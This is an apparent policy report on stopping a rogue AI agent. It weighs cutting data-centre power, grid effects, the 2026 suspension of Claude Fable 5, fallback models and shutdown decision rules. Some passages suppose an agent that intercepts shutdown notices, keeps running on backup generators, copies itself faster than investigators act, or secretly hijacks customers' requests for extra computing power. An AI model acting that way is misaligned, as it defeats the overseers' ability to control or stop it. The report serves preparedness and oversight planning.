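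With an hour's notice, tenants could save their work, shut down their machines properly and move urgent services elsewhere, and the generators could supply power for that hour. But in the Brown illustration the agent controls what one of the tenants sees, so a notice sent to all tenants could reach the agent. The operator could leave that tenant off the notice, or cut its network connection before warning the others.

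Cutting power can also make computers overheat, because they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat and the batteries that keep them running may not power the cooling equipment. If responders disabled the generators and left the batteries connected, a hall could heat up for several minutes before the computers stopped. AI servers are especially vulnerable to this because each rack uses so much power. Most machines shut themselves down before the heat damages them, but a forced shutdown can still lose data. Disabling the cooling would therefore be a poor way to stop an agent, since it would also overheat nearby machines.

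### What a sudden loss of demand does to the grid

A power grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. If a large load suddenly disconnects, the generators briefly produce too much electricity and speed up, so the grid's frequency rises above its normal level, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a power station, but not for a loss of demand on this scale, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, compares the effect to a large nuclear plant unexpectedly starting at full power, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

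NERC's *Incident Review* of the July 2024 event found that grid operators had not anticipated losing 1,500 MW of demand at once. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took four minutes to settle, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was holding the voltage up. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) describes how about 40 data centres disconnected from the grid together in February 2025. They had been drawing enough power to supply more than a million homes. After one of these events, PJM's Mike Bryson asked what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW were lost (quoted in MishTalk).

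*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes how data centres on PJM's grid suddenly switched to backup power. At 07:56 on 22 July, a conductor pulled out of its fitting on a 230,000-volt line belonging to the utility Dominion. Protective equipment cut off the line within about a twentieth of a second and then, as designed, tried to reconnect it several times. Within half a minute, about 3,000 MW of data-centre load had moved to backup power. The voltage rose, and roughly a minute later about 1,100 MW more followed.

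The net drop was about 3,800 MW, more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's area and nearly 4% of PJM's. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM told power stations to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. 404 Media reported that power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago and blamed a disconnecting data centre, although the broken line came first and probably caused some of the flickering. PJM found no significant effect on reliability, despite the large swings in voltage and frequency.

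The grid therefore coped with an unplanned loss far larger than any single building would cause. In 2024, the individual data-centre loads that dropped off ranged from 2 to 85 MW (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*). The 2026 loss was about 45 times the largest of these. Cutting off one building should cause the grid little trouble, especially if the utility warns PJM first.

Cutting off a whole cluster could be more serious. Dominion puts the maximum load of data centres at about 4,250 MW in Loudoun County and 2,190 MW in Prince William County. The two peaks may not coincide, but if they did, losing both clusters would remove about 1.7 times as much load as the 2026 event. The high voltage might also push neighbouring data centres onto backup power, as it did in July.

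A utility could avoid most of this by disconnecting the sites a few at a time while power stations reduced their output. The delay would make very little difference, since backup generators would keep the computers running for hours anyway. Cutting off a cluster abruptly makes sense only if responders can disable its backup power at the same time.

A utility crew would also have to watch for electricity coming from the data centres. During the 2026 event, one data centre fed current back into the faulty line, so a line that the utility has switched off could still be live.

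### One building, a substation or a region

A substation takes power from high-voltage lines and distributes it to the surrounding area. Bauer counts about 60 data-centre connections on 25 to 30 substations in the 2024 event, or roughly two for each substation. The average connection lost about 25 MW. Suppose a rogue agent uses 1 MW of rented capacity at one of these sites. Its share of the electricity gives a rough measure of selectivity:

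| What loses power | Data-centre load | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's racks | 1 MW | 100% |
| One average connection | 25 MW | 4% |
| A substation with two average connections | 50 MW | 2% |
| The Loudoun County cluster at its maximum | 4,250 MW | 0.02% |

The real figures for a substation or region would be lower, because the table leaves out homes, shops and everything else that shares the supply. Those customers would also lose power before the agent did. Most homes have no generator, so their lights would go out immediately, as would traffic signals and perhaps some people's oxygen machines. The agent would keep running for the first day or so, and during that time a regional power cut could harm a great many people and still have zero coverage.

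If the cut outlasted the generators, the damage would spread well beyond the region. According to Dominion's slides, the Loudoun and Prince William clusters process 70% of the world's internet traffic. People in the industry have repeated that figure for years and it is hard to verify, but even 7% would be a lot of traffic to interrupt to shut down one agent.

Cutting power to a single building avoids most of this harm, but only if the utility can isolate the building. A large data centre may have its own substation, which makes this easy. A small one may share a line with its neighbours, so the utility would need to open a switch closer to the building. Many sites also have two or more grid connections in case one fails, so disconnecting only one might leave the building with power.

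Utilities could map these connections before an emergency. Draft NERC rules summarised by Wharton would require the owners and operators of computing sites to register if a site draws at least 50 MW and connects at 100,000 volts or more. Registration would help responders know whom to call about the largest sites, but it would miss many others, since the average connection in the 2024 event was half the 50 MW threshold.

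### Separating AI from other computing

Even a perfectly isolated building is a poor target for a power cut if it also houses a hospital's records. Putting AI work in its own building would reduce the collateral damage, because cutting the power there would not disrupt banks, clinics or ordinary websites.

Separation could also work within a building. Suppose a 25 MW co-location site put all its AI customers in a 5 MW hall with its own switches, batteries and generators. Shutting down that hall would stop the 1 MW agent and 4 MW of other AI work, but leave the remaining 20 MW on. Selectivity would rise from 4% to 20%. The hall would need a separate backup supply as well as a separate grid feed, because generators shared with the rest of the building would keep the agent running.

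Rearranging existing buildings in this way would be expensive. Operators would have to buy duplicate batteries and generators, and they would lose the savings they get from letting customers share equipment. Many ordinary services also now have AI built into them, and moving the AI to another site can slow those services down. New buildings are a better opportunity, particularly the large campuses that companies are already constructing mainly for AI.

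Separating AI from other computing protects customers who do not use AI, but it also puts more AI services in the same place, so cutting the power there could interrupt more of them at once. A hospital's patient records might stay online while the AI tool its doctors use to read scans stops working.

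## Harm to the people and services that depend on the AI

A shutdown can do damage without affecting any shared buildings, cables or power lines. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. The government was worried about a technique that got past some of Fable's safeguards, and nobody alleged a loss of control.

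The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outlook Business reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Without a narrower tool, it switched both models off for everybody, including users the order did not cover. General access to Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, and nobody lost electricity or internet access, so the harm was limited to people who used the two models or relied on somebody who did.

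### How much people depend on AI services

Use of AI is easier to measure than dependence on it. In February 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub came from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's economic researchers found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Other industries are also adopting AI. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees and build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and government.

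METR also tried to compare programmers working with and without AI, but had trouble getting participants to comply. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, says this was because developers relied on AI so heavily that they would not join the group working without it. That shows they dislike giving it up, but they might still manage reasonably well if they had to, and only an actual interruption can test this.

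### How the harm spreads

When a provider stops a model, requests to it start returning errors. A person who sees one can wait or do something else. During an outage of Claude on 24 February 2026, users filed more than 4,700 error reports, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The 90% in the headline is a startup founder's remark, not a measurement. The number of reports is also a poor guide to the damage, since software does not file them and most people who hit an error don't either.

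Software that calls a model may handle the interruption worse than a person would. Programmers often write it to retry after an error, which works when the failure lasts a few seconds. If the model is unavailable for weeks, the program keeps retrying while work piles up.

A shutdown can also stop an agent halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has paid 212 of 500 invoices when it is shut down. If a replacement starts from the top of the list, it pays 212 suppliers twice, and if nobody restarts the job, 288 suppliers go unpaid. A complete record of the agent's payments would let a replacement continue from invoice 213. Letting the agent finish would also avoid the problem, but responders can hardly allow that if they think the agent is dangerous.

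Some processes no longer have enough people to take over if the AI is shut down. An insurer whose AI handles 6,000 claims a day would need 150 clerks to replace it if each could handle 40 a day. Even if the insurer could hire that many, they would need training, and the employees who understood the old procedure may have left.

Customers who can switch will turn to rival providers, which may not have the capacity to serve them. Suppose the stopped provider handled 40% of all requests, its rivals handled the other 60%, and each rival could take on a fifth more. The rivals could absorb 12 percentage points, leaving 28% of all requests unanswered. If they accepted everyone anyway, their service would slow for existing customers who had never used the dangerous model. The rivals' best models might also be unavailable. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*,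 reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

### What happened to programmers who lost Fable 5

The suspension let researchers measure what people lose when they can no longer use a model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, but never Fable. The main measure was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that projects accepted within seven days. Comparing how this share changed in each group removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

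During the suspension, Fable 5's share of its users' pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, and Opus 4.8 took over most of the work. The acceptance rate hardly changed. It was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The programmers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release and 5.2 after its return. Only 27% of their pull requests named Fable once it was back, though usage limits under most subscriptions may partly explain that.

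This finding is reassuring, but only about a nearly ideal case. Fable had been out for three days, so few people could have built anything important on it, and Opus 4.8 scored only about 11 points lower on a well-known coding test. Hua suggests that programmers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% had been merged by the same programmers who opened them, so acceptance mainly shows that the programmer was satisfied. The method also cannot detect overload. If former Fable users slowed Opus 4.8 down for everyone, both groups would have been affected equally and the comparison would not have shown it.

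Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 took away a whole service. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that the productivity of novice programmers on GitHub fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Intermediate and advanced programmers showed no significant change. The two cases differ too much to compare directly, but in both, the people who coped had either another good model or enough skill of their own. Neither study covers hospitals, utilities or other services where an interruption could cost lives.

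### Restricting a model before shutting it down

Developers can often do something less drastic than a shutdown. The idea of a graded response goes back to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that builds on an earlier list of safety controls. It sets out five kinds of correction:

- restricting particular users, or admitting only approved ones
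- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering capabilities
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down

Developers can combine these options and use them in any order. This requires control over access to the model, so the approach does not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to hurt customers more than targeted restrictions because it can break every application built on the model. In some industries that could cause deaths or serious economic harm. They expect the problem to grow as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive tasks. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. Fable had also been out for three days. Withdrawing a model that banks and hospitals had used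 for two years would be much harder.

Harm to customers also gives the developer a reason to delay a shutdown, because customers whose applications break may leave for a competitor, possibly a less careful one. Milder corrections can cause harm too. If a developer reduces the amount of text a model can take in at once, any application that sends longer documents will fail.

One of the paper's scenarios shows why a developer might still choose a temporary shutdown. Someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to devise prompts that defeat the filters on another company's product, Model C. Model C starts giving out dangerous biological information, and its developer cannot fix the filters fast enough. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers, but the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so the developer removes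 access for everyone.

Safety-critical customers get help first and move to less capable systems or human operators. Meanwhile, the developer uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences, tests them, and then restores the service. In this scenario, exempting essential customers from the shutdown to limit the damage would have left the attackers a way in.

### Safe fallback

Moving customers to a weaker system works much better if someone has arranged it beforehand. Proposals for "safe fallback" would make such arrangements routine, and perhaps compulsory, much as hospitals must have backup power. The process has four steps:

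1. Before any emergency, the developer and its customers choose a fallback for each important use and test it on realistic work.
2. When the alarm comes, the developer stops the dangerous model and sends its requests to the fallback, usually an older or weaker model that people have more reason to trust. It may need to rewrite the prompts to suit that model.
3. While the fallback is running, staff check more of its work and postpone anything it cannot do.
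4. The developer finds and fixes the fault, tests the repaired model and moves customers back.

The right fallback depends largely on how long the work can wait. The times below are only rough illustrations.

| Use of the AI | Tolerable interruption | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring a student | Days | None needed |
| Processing invoices | A day or two | Staff handle urgent ones and the rest wait |
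| Reading emergency scans | Minutes | Radiologists on call, helped by an older model |
| Checking card payments for fraud | Seconds | Simpler software that is already running |
| Steering heavy machinery | Less than a second | A controller on the machine that brings it to a safe stop |

A fallback model also needs chips to run on. Stopping only the dangerous model frees the chips it was using, and a weaker fallback will often need fewer of them. Cutting power to the data centre shuts those chips down too, so the fallback would need spare capacity at another site.

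When Fable was suspended, the software company Cosmic automatically moved every affected agent and workflow to Opus 4.8, as it reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026). They stayed there after Fable returned unless customers switched them back by hand. This is a sensible default because a customer may want to test a restored model before relying on it.

Fallback can also work one request at a time. When Fable's safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends that request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Hua notes that on one coding test, about one in five Fable runs fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Switching models for individual requests is far less disruptive than stopping Fable entirely, but it relies on the filter detecting dangerous requests, and the government had ordered the suspension because Fable's safeguards could be bypassed.

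### When the fallback has the same fault

The fallback may be as dangerous as the model it replaces. The government was alarmed by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Opus 4.8 and models from other companies, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

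Anthropic takes this as evidence that the behaviour was routine and harmless, a conclusion the company had an obvious interest in reaching. But even if the ability was dangerous, suspending Fable did little to limit access to that particular exploit, because most of Fable's users had moved to another model that had the same ability.

The problem is worse when a model misbehaves and nobody yet knows why. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power for a task of its own. The developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether they would do the same. This is prudent, but it leaves customers with no fallback from that developer.

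The same scenario shows that exempting essential services from an automatic shutdown can leave them connected to a malfunctioning model longer than other customers. At first, about 15% of responses have nothing to do with what the customer asked. People see only a tenth of these, because the rest go straight to other software. Even if users flagged every bad response they saw, they would flag only 1.5% of all responses, below the 3% that triggers the shutdown. The shutdown might not happen until 30% of responses were wrong. It then exempts a short list of essential customers, who keep receiving unrelated answers until staff work out what is happening and stop the model completely.

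An older model from the same developer is the easiest fallback to substitute, because it probably accepts the same prompts and connects to the same tools, but it is also the most likely to share the fault that prompted the shutdown. A competitor's model may have different faults but need more adaptation. Ordinary software and human staff are even less likely to share the fault, but they may be too slow or unable to do the work. An important service might need both a similar model for quick recovery and a more independent system in case that model is also unsafe.

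### When the fallback cannot do the job

The suspension of Mythos 5 took a specialised tool away from people who thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, many of which were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, writing that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". According to Outlook Business, the European Union's cybersecurity agency had been about to gain access when it learned that it would not.

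The executives had a commercial interest in getting the models back, and the letter does not establish that the suspension led to any successful attack. But the concern is reasonable, because if a rogue agent were breaking into hospitals, the people trying to stop it might need the same model that the government wanted to switch off.

A weak fallback can also do more harm than having no fallback. If an AI that reads medical scans stops working, doctors know they must read the scans themselves, but if a less accurate model replaces it without notice, they may trust results they should be checking. Customers therefore need to know when a fallback is running, and some should set a minimum standard for fallbacks and stop the service if none meets it. For decisions such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that limiting AI's role from the start may be wiser than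 relying on a fallback.

### Preparing for an ordered shutdown

The events of 2026 led lawyers and journalists to give organisations more specific advice. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to review how deeply AI models were built into their systems and what they would need to keep operating. Members of Congress then proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order shutdowns and includes a provision on backup systems. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden order could disrupt a firm's operations unless it can switch to another model immediately.

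The same preparation helps with ordinary breakdowns, which makes the expense easier to justify. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analyses 156 serious incidents in services that run AI models and recommends automated switching to recover quickly. But two providers may depend on the same third company. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted services worldwide, including ChatGPT (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). A firm whose main model and fallback both relied on Cloudflare could have lost them at the same time.

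O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers' contracts reserve the right to restrict a model in an emergency, and exempt such emergencies from any promise to keep the service running. Otherwise, the threat of penalties could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon. They also want developers to keep lists of whom to contact first and to require customers in critical industries to maintain fallbacks. They concede that some customers will neglect their fallbacks even if the contract requires them.

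A customer may have very little time to act. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply on a Friday evening, so it could not have given its customers much notice, and a firm whose plan required a manager's approval might have waited until Monday. Firms could test their plans by switching off their main model for an afternoon and seeing which processes fail. They should also practise switching back, because a restored model may behave differently. When Fable returned, its new filter blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a workflow that ran smoothly in early June might not have in July.

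## How expected damage affects the decision to shut down, and the argument for narrower tools

The damage from a shutdown is immediate and public, while the disaster that officials hope to prevent might never have happened. Anyone who had to choose would be tempted to wait for better evidence, especially if hospitals or payment systems would go offline. The case for narrower tools starts from that temptation:

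1. Officials and companies order costly shutdowns late or never.
2. While they wait, the AI does more harm and makes more copies of itself.
3. Narrower tools could stop enough of the system to be worth using.
4. Those tools would create no greater danger of their own.
5. Developers and governments should therefore build them before an emergency.

Whether narrower tools would work is a technical question, and the answer depends on the method. They would have to be ready before an emergency, which may allow only a few hours, too little time to write the software, agree the procedures and train the staff. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a similar point on a larger scale. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They think people who disagree about whether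 humanity should stop should still agree that it ought to be able to. However, their switch would be much broader than the tools discussed here, and they want governments to use it eventually.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose officials think there is a probability p that the danger is real. If it is real, the AI will do harm H unless somebody stops it. A shutdown would prevent a share e of that harm, and would cause collateral damage C whether or not the danger was real. On average it prevents p × e × H, so it is worth ordering when

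p × e × H > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (e × H).

The share e can be much lower than coverage, because the surviving copies may rebuild the rest.

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the collateral damage matters.

| | Broad shutdown | Narrow shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake (H) | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Share of harm prevented (e) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Collateral damage (C) | $100 billion | $1 billion |
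| Probability needed to justify it | 20% | about 0.3% |

The narrow shutdown prevents less harm, but officials could justify it at a sixtieth of the probability needed to justify the broad one. If they have both tools, they should choose the one with the larger expected gain, p × e × H − C. At a probability of 10%, the narrow shutdown gains $29 billion and the broad one loses $50 billion. At 80%, the broad one gains $300 billion and the narrow one $239 billion. The expected gains are equal at a probability of about 50%.

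Having a narrow tool therefore raises the probability at which a broad shutdown makes sense from 20% to about 50%. Between those probabilities, officials with the narrow tool would let the AI do more harm than officials without it, but the total damage, including collateral damage, would be lower.

The rule has weaknesses. It treats a dollar lost by a bank and a dollar lost by a clinic alike, and it requires putting a dollar value on deaths. If H is human extinction, almost any probability would justify almost any damage, and few people would accept that as a reason to set off an electromagnetic pulse. No one can reliably tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.03% one, so in practice a threshold that low means acting on nearly every alarm that a competent person takes seriously.

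The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. This is an argument for preparation, which is much less damaging than a shutdown. In the example, 5% is fifteen times the probability needed to justify the narrow shutdown, but the broad one would require a probability of 20%.

### How waiting changes the decision

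Investigators learn more as time passes, so if the danger is real, p should rise. But if the AI is copying itself, a shutdown prevents less and less of the harm. Suppose the broad shutdown in the example becomes less effective like this:

| Time since the alarm | Probability that the danger is real | Share of harm prevented | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5 | 20% |
| One day | 30% | 0.3 | 33% |
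| Two days | 60% | 0.15 | 67% |

Officials who followed the rule perfectly would never order the shutdown, even as they grew steadily more certain of the danger, and each day they would be right not to act.

This result depends on the AI spreading faster than the investigation proceeds. If the copies stayed where they were, a shutdown a day later would still prevent half the harm, and the officials would order it because 30% is more than 20%. Waiting can make sense when a few hours of checking might avert $100 billion of pointless damage.

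Checking first makes much less sense with the narrow tool. Officials could justify using it as soon as the alarm came, at a probability of 10%. If its share of harm prevented fell from 0.3 to 0.18 over the first day, each hour of delay would cost an average of

0.1 × 0.005 × $1 trillion = $500 million.

After two hours, the delay would have done as much damage as the shutdown. It would be better to stop the system at once, investigate, and restore it if nothing was wrong.

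Acting so readily means shutting systems down over many false alarms. Suppose that over some years there are 100 alarms, each with a 1% chance of being real. Officials with only the broad tool would ignore all of them, while officials with the narrow tool would act on all of them, and on average 99 of the 100 shutdowns would be mistakes. Together, the narrow shutdowns would do $100 billion of damage, as much as one broad shutdown, and would prevent $300 billion of harm on average.

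That trade-off is still worthwhile, but it may not last. After dozens of false alarms, staff might start ignoring them and customers might demand exemptions. The officials would also look foolish in 99 of every 100 cases.

### Officials in simulated emergencies

No government has yet had to decide whether to disrupt a whole country to stop a rogue AI, so the closest evidence comes from simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

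In the first half, a cyberattack has hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

The players disagreed most about whom to blame, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it had attacked, but wanted its help in locking down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. In two runs, they also argued over what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

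Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they looked for ways to attack them, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In every run, they doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a wide scale, and asked what options it had for stopping only the riskiest ones. They wanted estimates of the wider social and economic effects, and plans that would avoid catastrophic harm to residents. Isolating suspect data centres was one of the few steps they favoured regardless of who was to blame.

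The exercise is reasonable evidence that officials would want narrower tools, but much weaker evidence that they would delay a broad shutdown without them. Smith and colleagues do not report that any group rejected or postponed one because of the collateral damage, and the players' doubts were largely about whether one was possible. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to take disruptive measures. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and none of them would have to answer for a real blackout.

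A better test would give some groups a narrow tool and compare how soon each group acted. This comparison seems feasible because RAND plans further runs in which players might have quicker ways to trace the attack or better-protected infrastructure.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public backing and state money. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a national asset. These are also harms from a shutdown, but they fall on the government, and a tool that spared bystanders would not prevent them.

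The European officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. A shutdown that caused little collateral damage could reduce this kind of delay, because officials could order it without first deciding whether there was a crisis. However, the exercises dealt with criminal misuse, and there might be less debate about a rogue agent.

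### The 2010 dispute over an internet "kill switch"

American politicians have argued before about whether a narrow emergency power is safer than a broad one. In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed letting the president declare a cyber emergency and order protective measures for the country's most critical infrastructure. Opponents called this an internet kill switch. Reason's *Internet Kill Switch?* reported that some critics objected to the existence of such a power, even if no president ever used it.

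The sponsors replied that the president already had a much blunter power. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a state or threat of war can close "any facility or station for wire communication". The president need not warn Congress, and the power lasts up to six months after the war or threat ends. The sponsors argued in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) that the more precise power they proposed would make a president "far less likely" to use the old one.

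Their bill would have required the president to use the "least disruptive means feasible". Emergencies would have lasted 30 days at a time, and no more than 120 days in total without congressional approval. Infrastructure owners could have proposed other measures that met the threat equally well.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2010), a civil-liberties group, welcomed several of these limits, which the sponsors had tightened after objections. The amended bill barred the government from restricting most traffic unless no other measure would work. But the group complained that the bill still did not specify what the government could order companies to do, and that its wording implied some authority to shut down or limit internet traffic.

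The bill expired without progress. TV Technology's *Cybersecurity senators say they wouldn't give U.S. president authority to kill Internet* reports that the sponsors had to defend the idea again in February 2011, after Egypt's government had cut off its citizens' internet access. They then added language to rule out a kill switch. Security Today's *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'* (2011) quotes Lieberman calling the notion "antithetical to our goal of providing precise and targeted authorities". That narrower version did not become law either, and the broad power of 1934 remained.

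The sponsors feared that a president would use a broad power too readily, whereas the argument for narrow AI tools assumes that officials will use broad ones too slowly. A narrow tool could help whether officials are hasty or slow. In the numerical example, it lets them act at a probability of 0.3% and gives them a reason not to order the broad shutdown until the probability reaches about 50%.

The dispute is weak evidence of how presidents behave. No president has used section 706 to close the internet, but none has faced an attack that came close to requiring it.

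### Cutting off mobile phones

Officials have been quick to shut down mobile networks over small areas. After the London transport bombings of July 2005, US authorities cut phone service in four New York road tunnels, fearing similar attacks there. They warned neither the phone companies nor the public. A later official review, NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, describes disorder in government and business at a time when people most needed to communicate. (NSTAC is a committee that advises the president on telecommunications.)

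The review attributes the decision to the federal government. But according to a news report from the time, quoted on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2005), the local Port Authority cut service in two of the tunnels, and the Department of Homeland Security said that no federal agency had recommended it. Confusion about who had given the order was one of the problems officials then tried to fix.

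Standard Operating Procedure 303, adopted in March 2006, lets a state's homeland security adviser or the federal Department of Homeland Security decide to shut down phone service in an area as small as one tunnel or as large as a whole metropolitan area. A national coordinating centre then asks a set of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, and confirms to the phone companies that the order is genuine. A similar process restores the service.

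In August 2011, BART, the San Francisco area's transit agency, cut all mobile service inside four stations for three hours to stop a protest. A BART officer had shot and killed a homeless man the month before, and an earlier protest had disrupted several stations but injured nobody, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

Both shutdowns were local, and officials ordered them quickly. This fits the idea that people are more willing to order a shutdown when they expect less damage, but two examples cannot show that the same officials would have hesitated over a bigger one. Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks* notes that early reports of a shutdown after the Boston Marathon bombing were false. Officials may have been reluctant to cut off a city's cell service during an emergency, or they may have seen no reason for a shutdown.

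The claim that officials delay shutdowns that would cause damage is plausible, mainly because they would take the blame, but nobody has documented it well. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is evidence against it. The US government may not have foreseen that Anthropic would have to switch the model off for everyone, but it was evidently willing to accept some disruption.

### Matching the damage to the severity of the incident

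Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework has three classes of response, from targeted measures (Class 0) to widespread emergency shutdown (Class 2). Gruetzemacher proposes settling part of the decision in advance by setting the threshold for each class at about the damage that class would do. If closing several cloud regions would cost $100 billion, an incident would have to threaten roughly that much damage to justify closing them.

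This is simpler than the decision rule and would be easier to agree on beforehand, but it gives the same answer only if the danger is certain and the shutdown would prevent all the harm. If the danger is 60% likely and the shutdown would prevent half the harm, the harm at stake should be at least $333 billion. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher also asks for extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level, but accepts that this confidence may take time.

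Gruetzemacher describes the trigger as the point when damage to society exceeds the threshold. If officials took this to mean damage that has already happened, they would let the AI do $100 billion of harm before responding, although no shutdown could undo that harm. A sensible threshold would count only the harm still to come.

The framework also separates accidents from incidents in which the AI resists. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. These would work much like the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices plunge. If the AI resists, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

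A circuit breaker shuts a system down automatically, so hesitant officials can't delay it, but it also removes the person who might have spotted a false alarm. That risk is tolerable when a shutdown would do little damage. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a mistaken shutdown would be so destructive. A narrower tool could therefore save time in two ways, by making officials more willing to act and by making automatic triggers reasonable.

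Governments could also reduce the damage from broad shutdowns. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power, arguing that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic measure if the country can survive it. A credible threat of shutdown might also deter an AI that was planning to seize control. Both ideas are plausible, but Gruetzemacher offers no evidence for either, and the second assumes that the AI weighs risks as a cautious human would.

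### Political misuse

A shutdown that does little collateral damage is easier to use in an emergency, but it is also easier to misuse. The BART case is the best evidence that people act quickly when a shutdown is small, but in that case the agency was silencing its critics. A government with a tool for stopping individual AI agents could use it against a newspaper, an opposition campaign or a company that had displeased the president.

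The usual reply is that the law can limit who may use the tool, for how long and on what evidence, as the 2010 bill would have done for infrastructure. Misusing a narrow tool also harms fewer people than misusing a broad one, but the misuse is easier to hide. People notice when a city's phones stop working, whereas the suspension of one group's AI account might look like a technical fault.

Secrecy can weaken the legal limits too. In 2012, EPIC asked for the text of the mobile shutdown protocol, including the questions meant to prevent unnecessary shutdowns. The Department of Homeland Security first replied that it could find no such records. EPIC sued and won, but in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the department could withhold much, if not all, of the text because releasing it might endanger lives. The department later released a version with parts blacked out.

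An AI shutdown protocol would raise the same difficulty, since a rogue agent could read anything the public could. One compromise would be to publish the rules on who may order a shutdown and report every use afterwards, but keep the technical details secret. Without such a compromise, it is hard to argue that narrow tools bring no greater danger of their own. In two runs of the RAND exercise, players raised civil-rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many products.

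### Greater risk-taking

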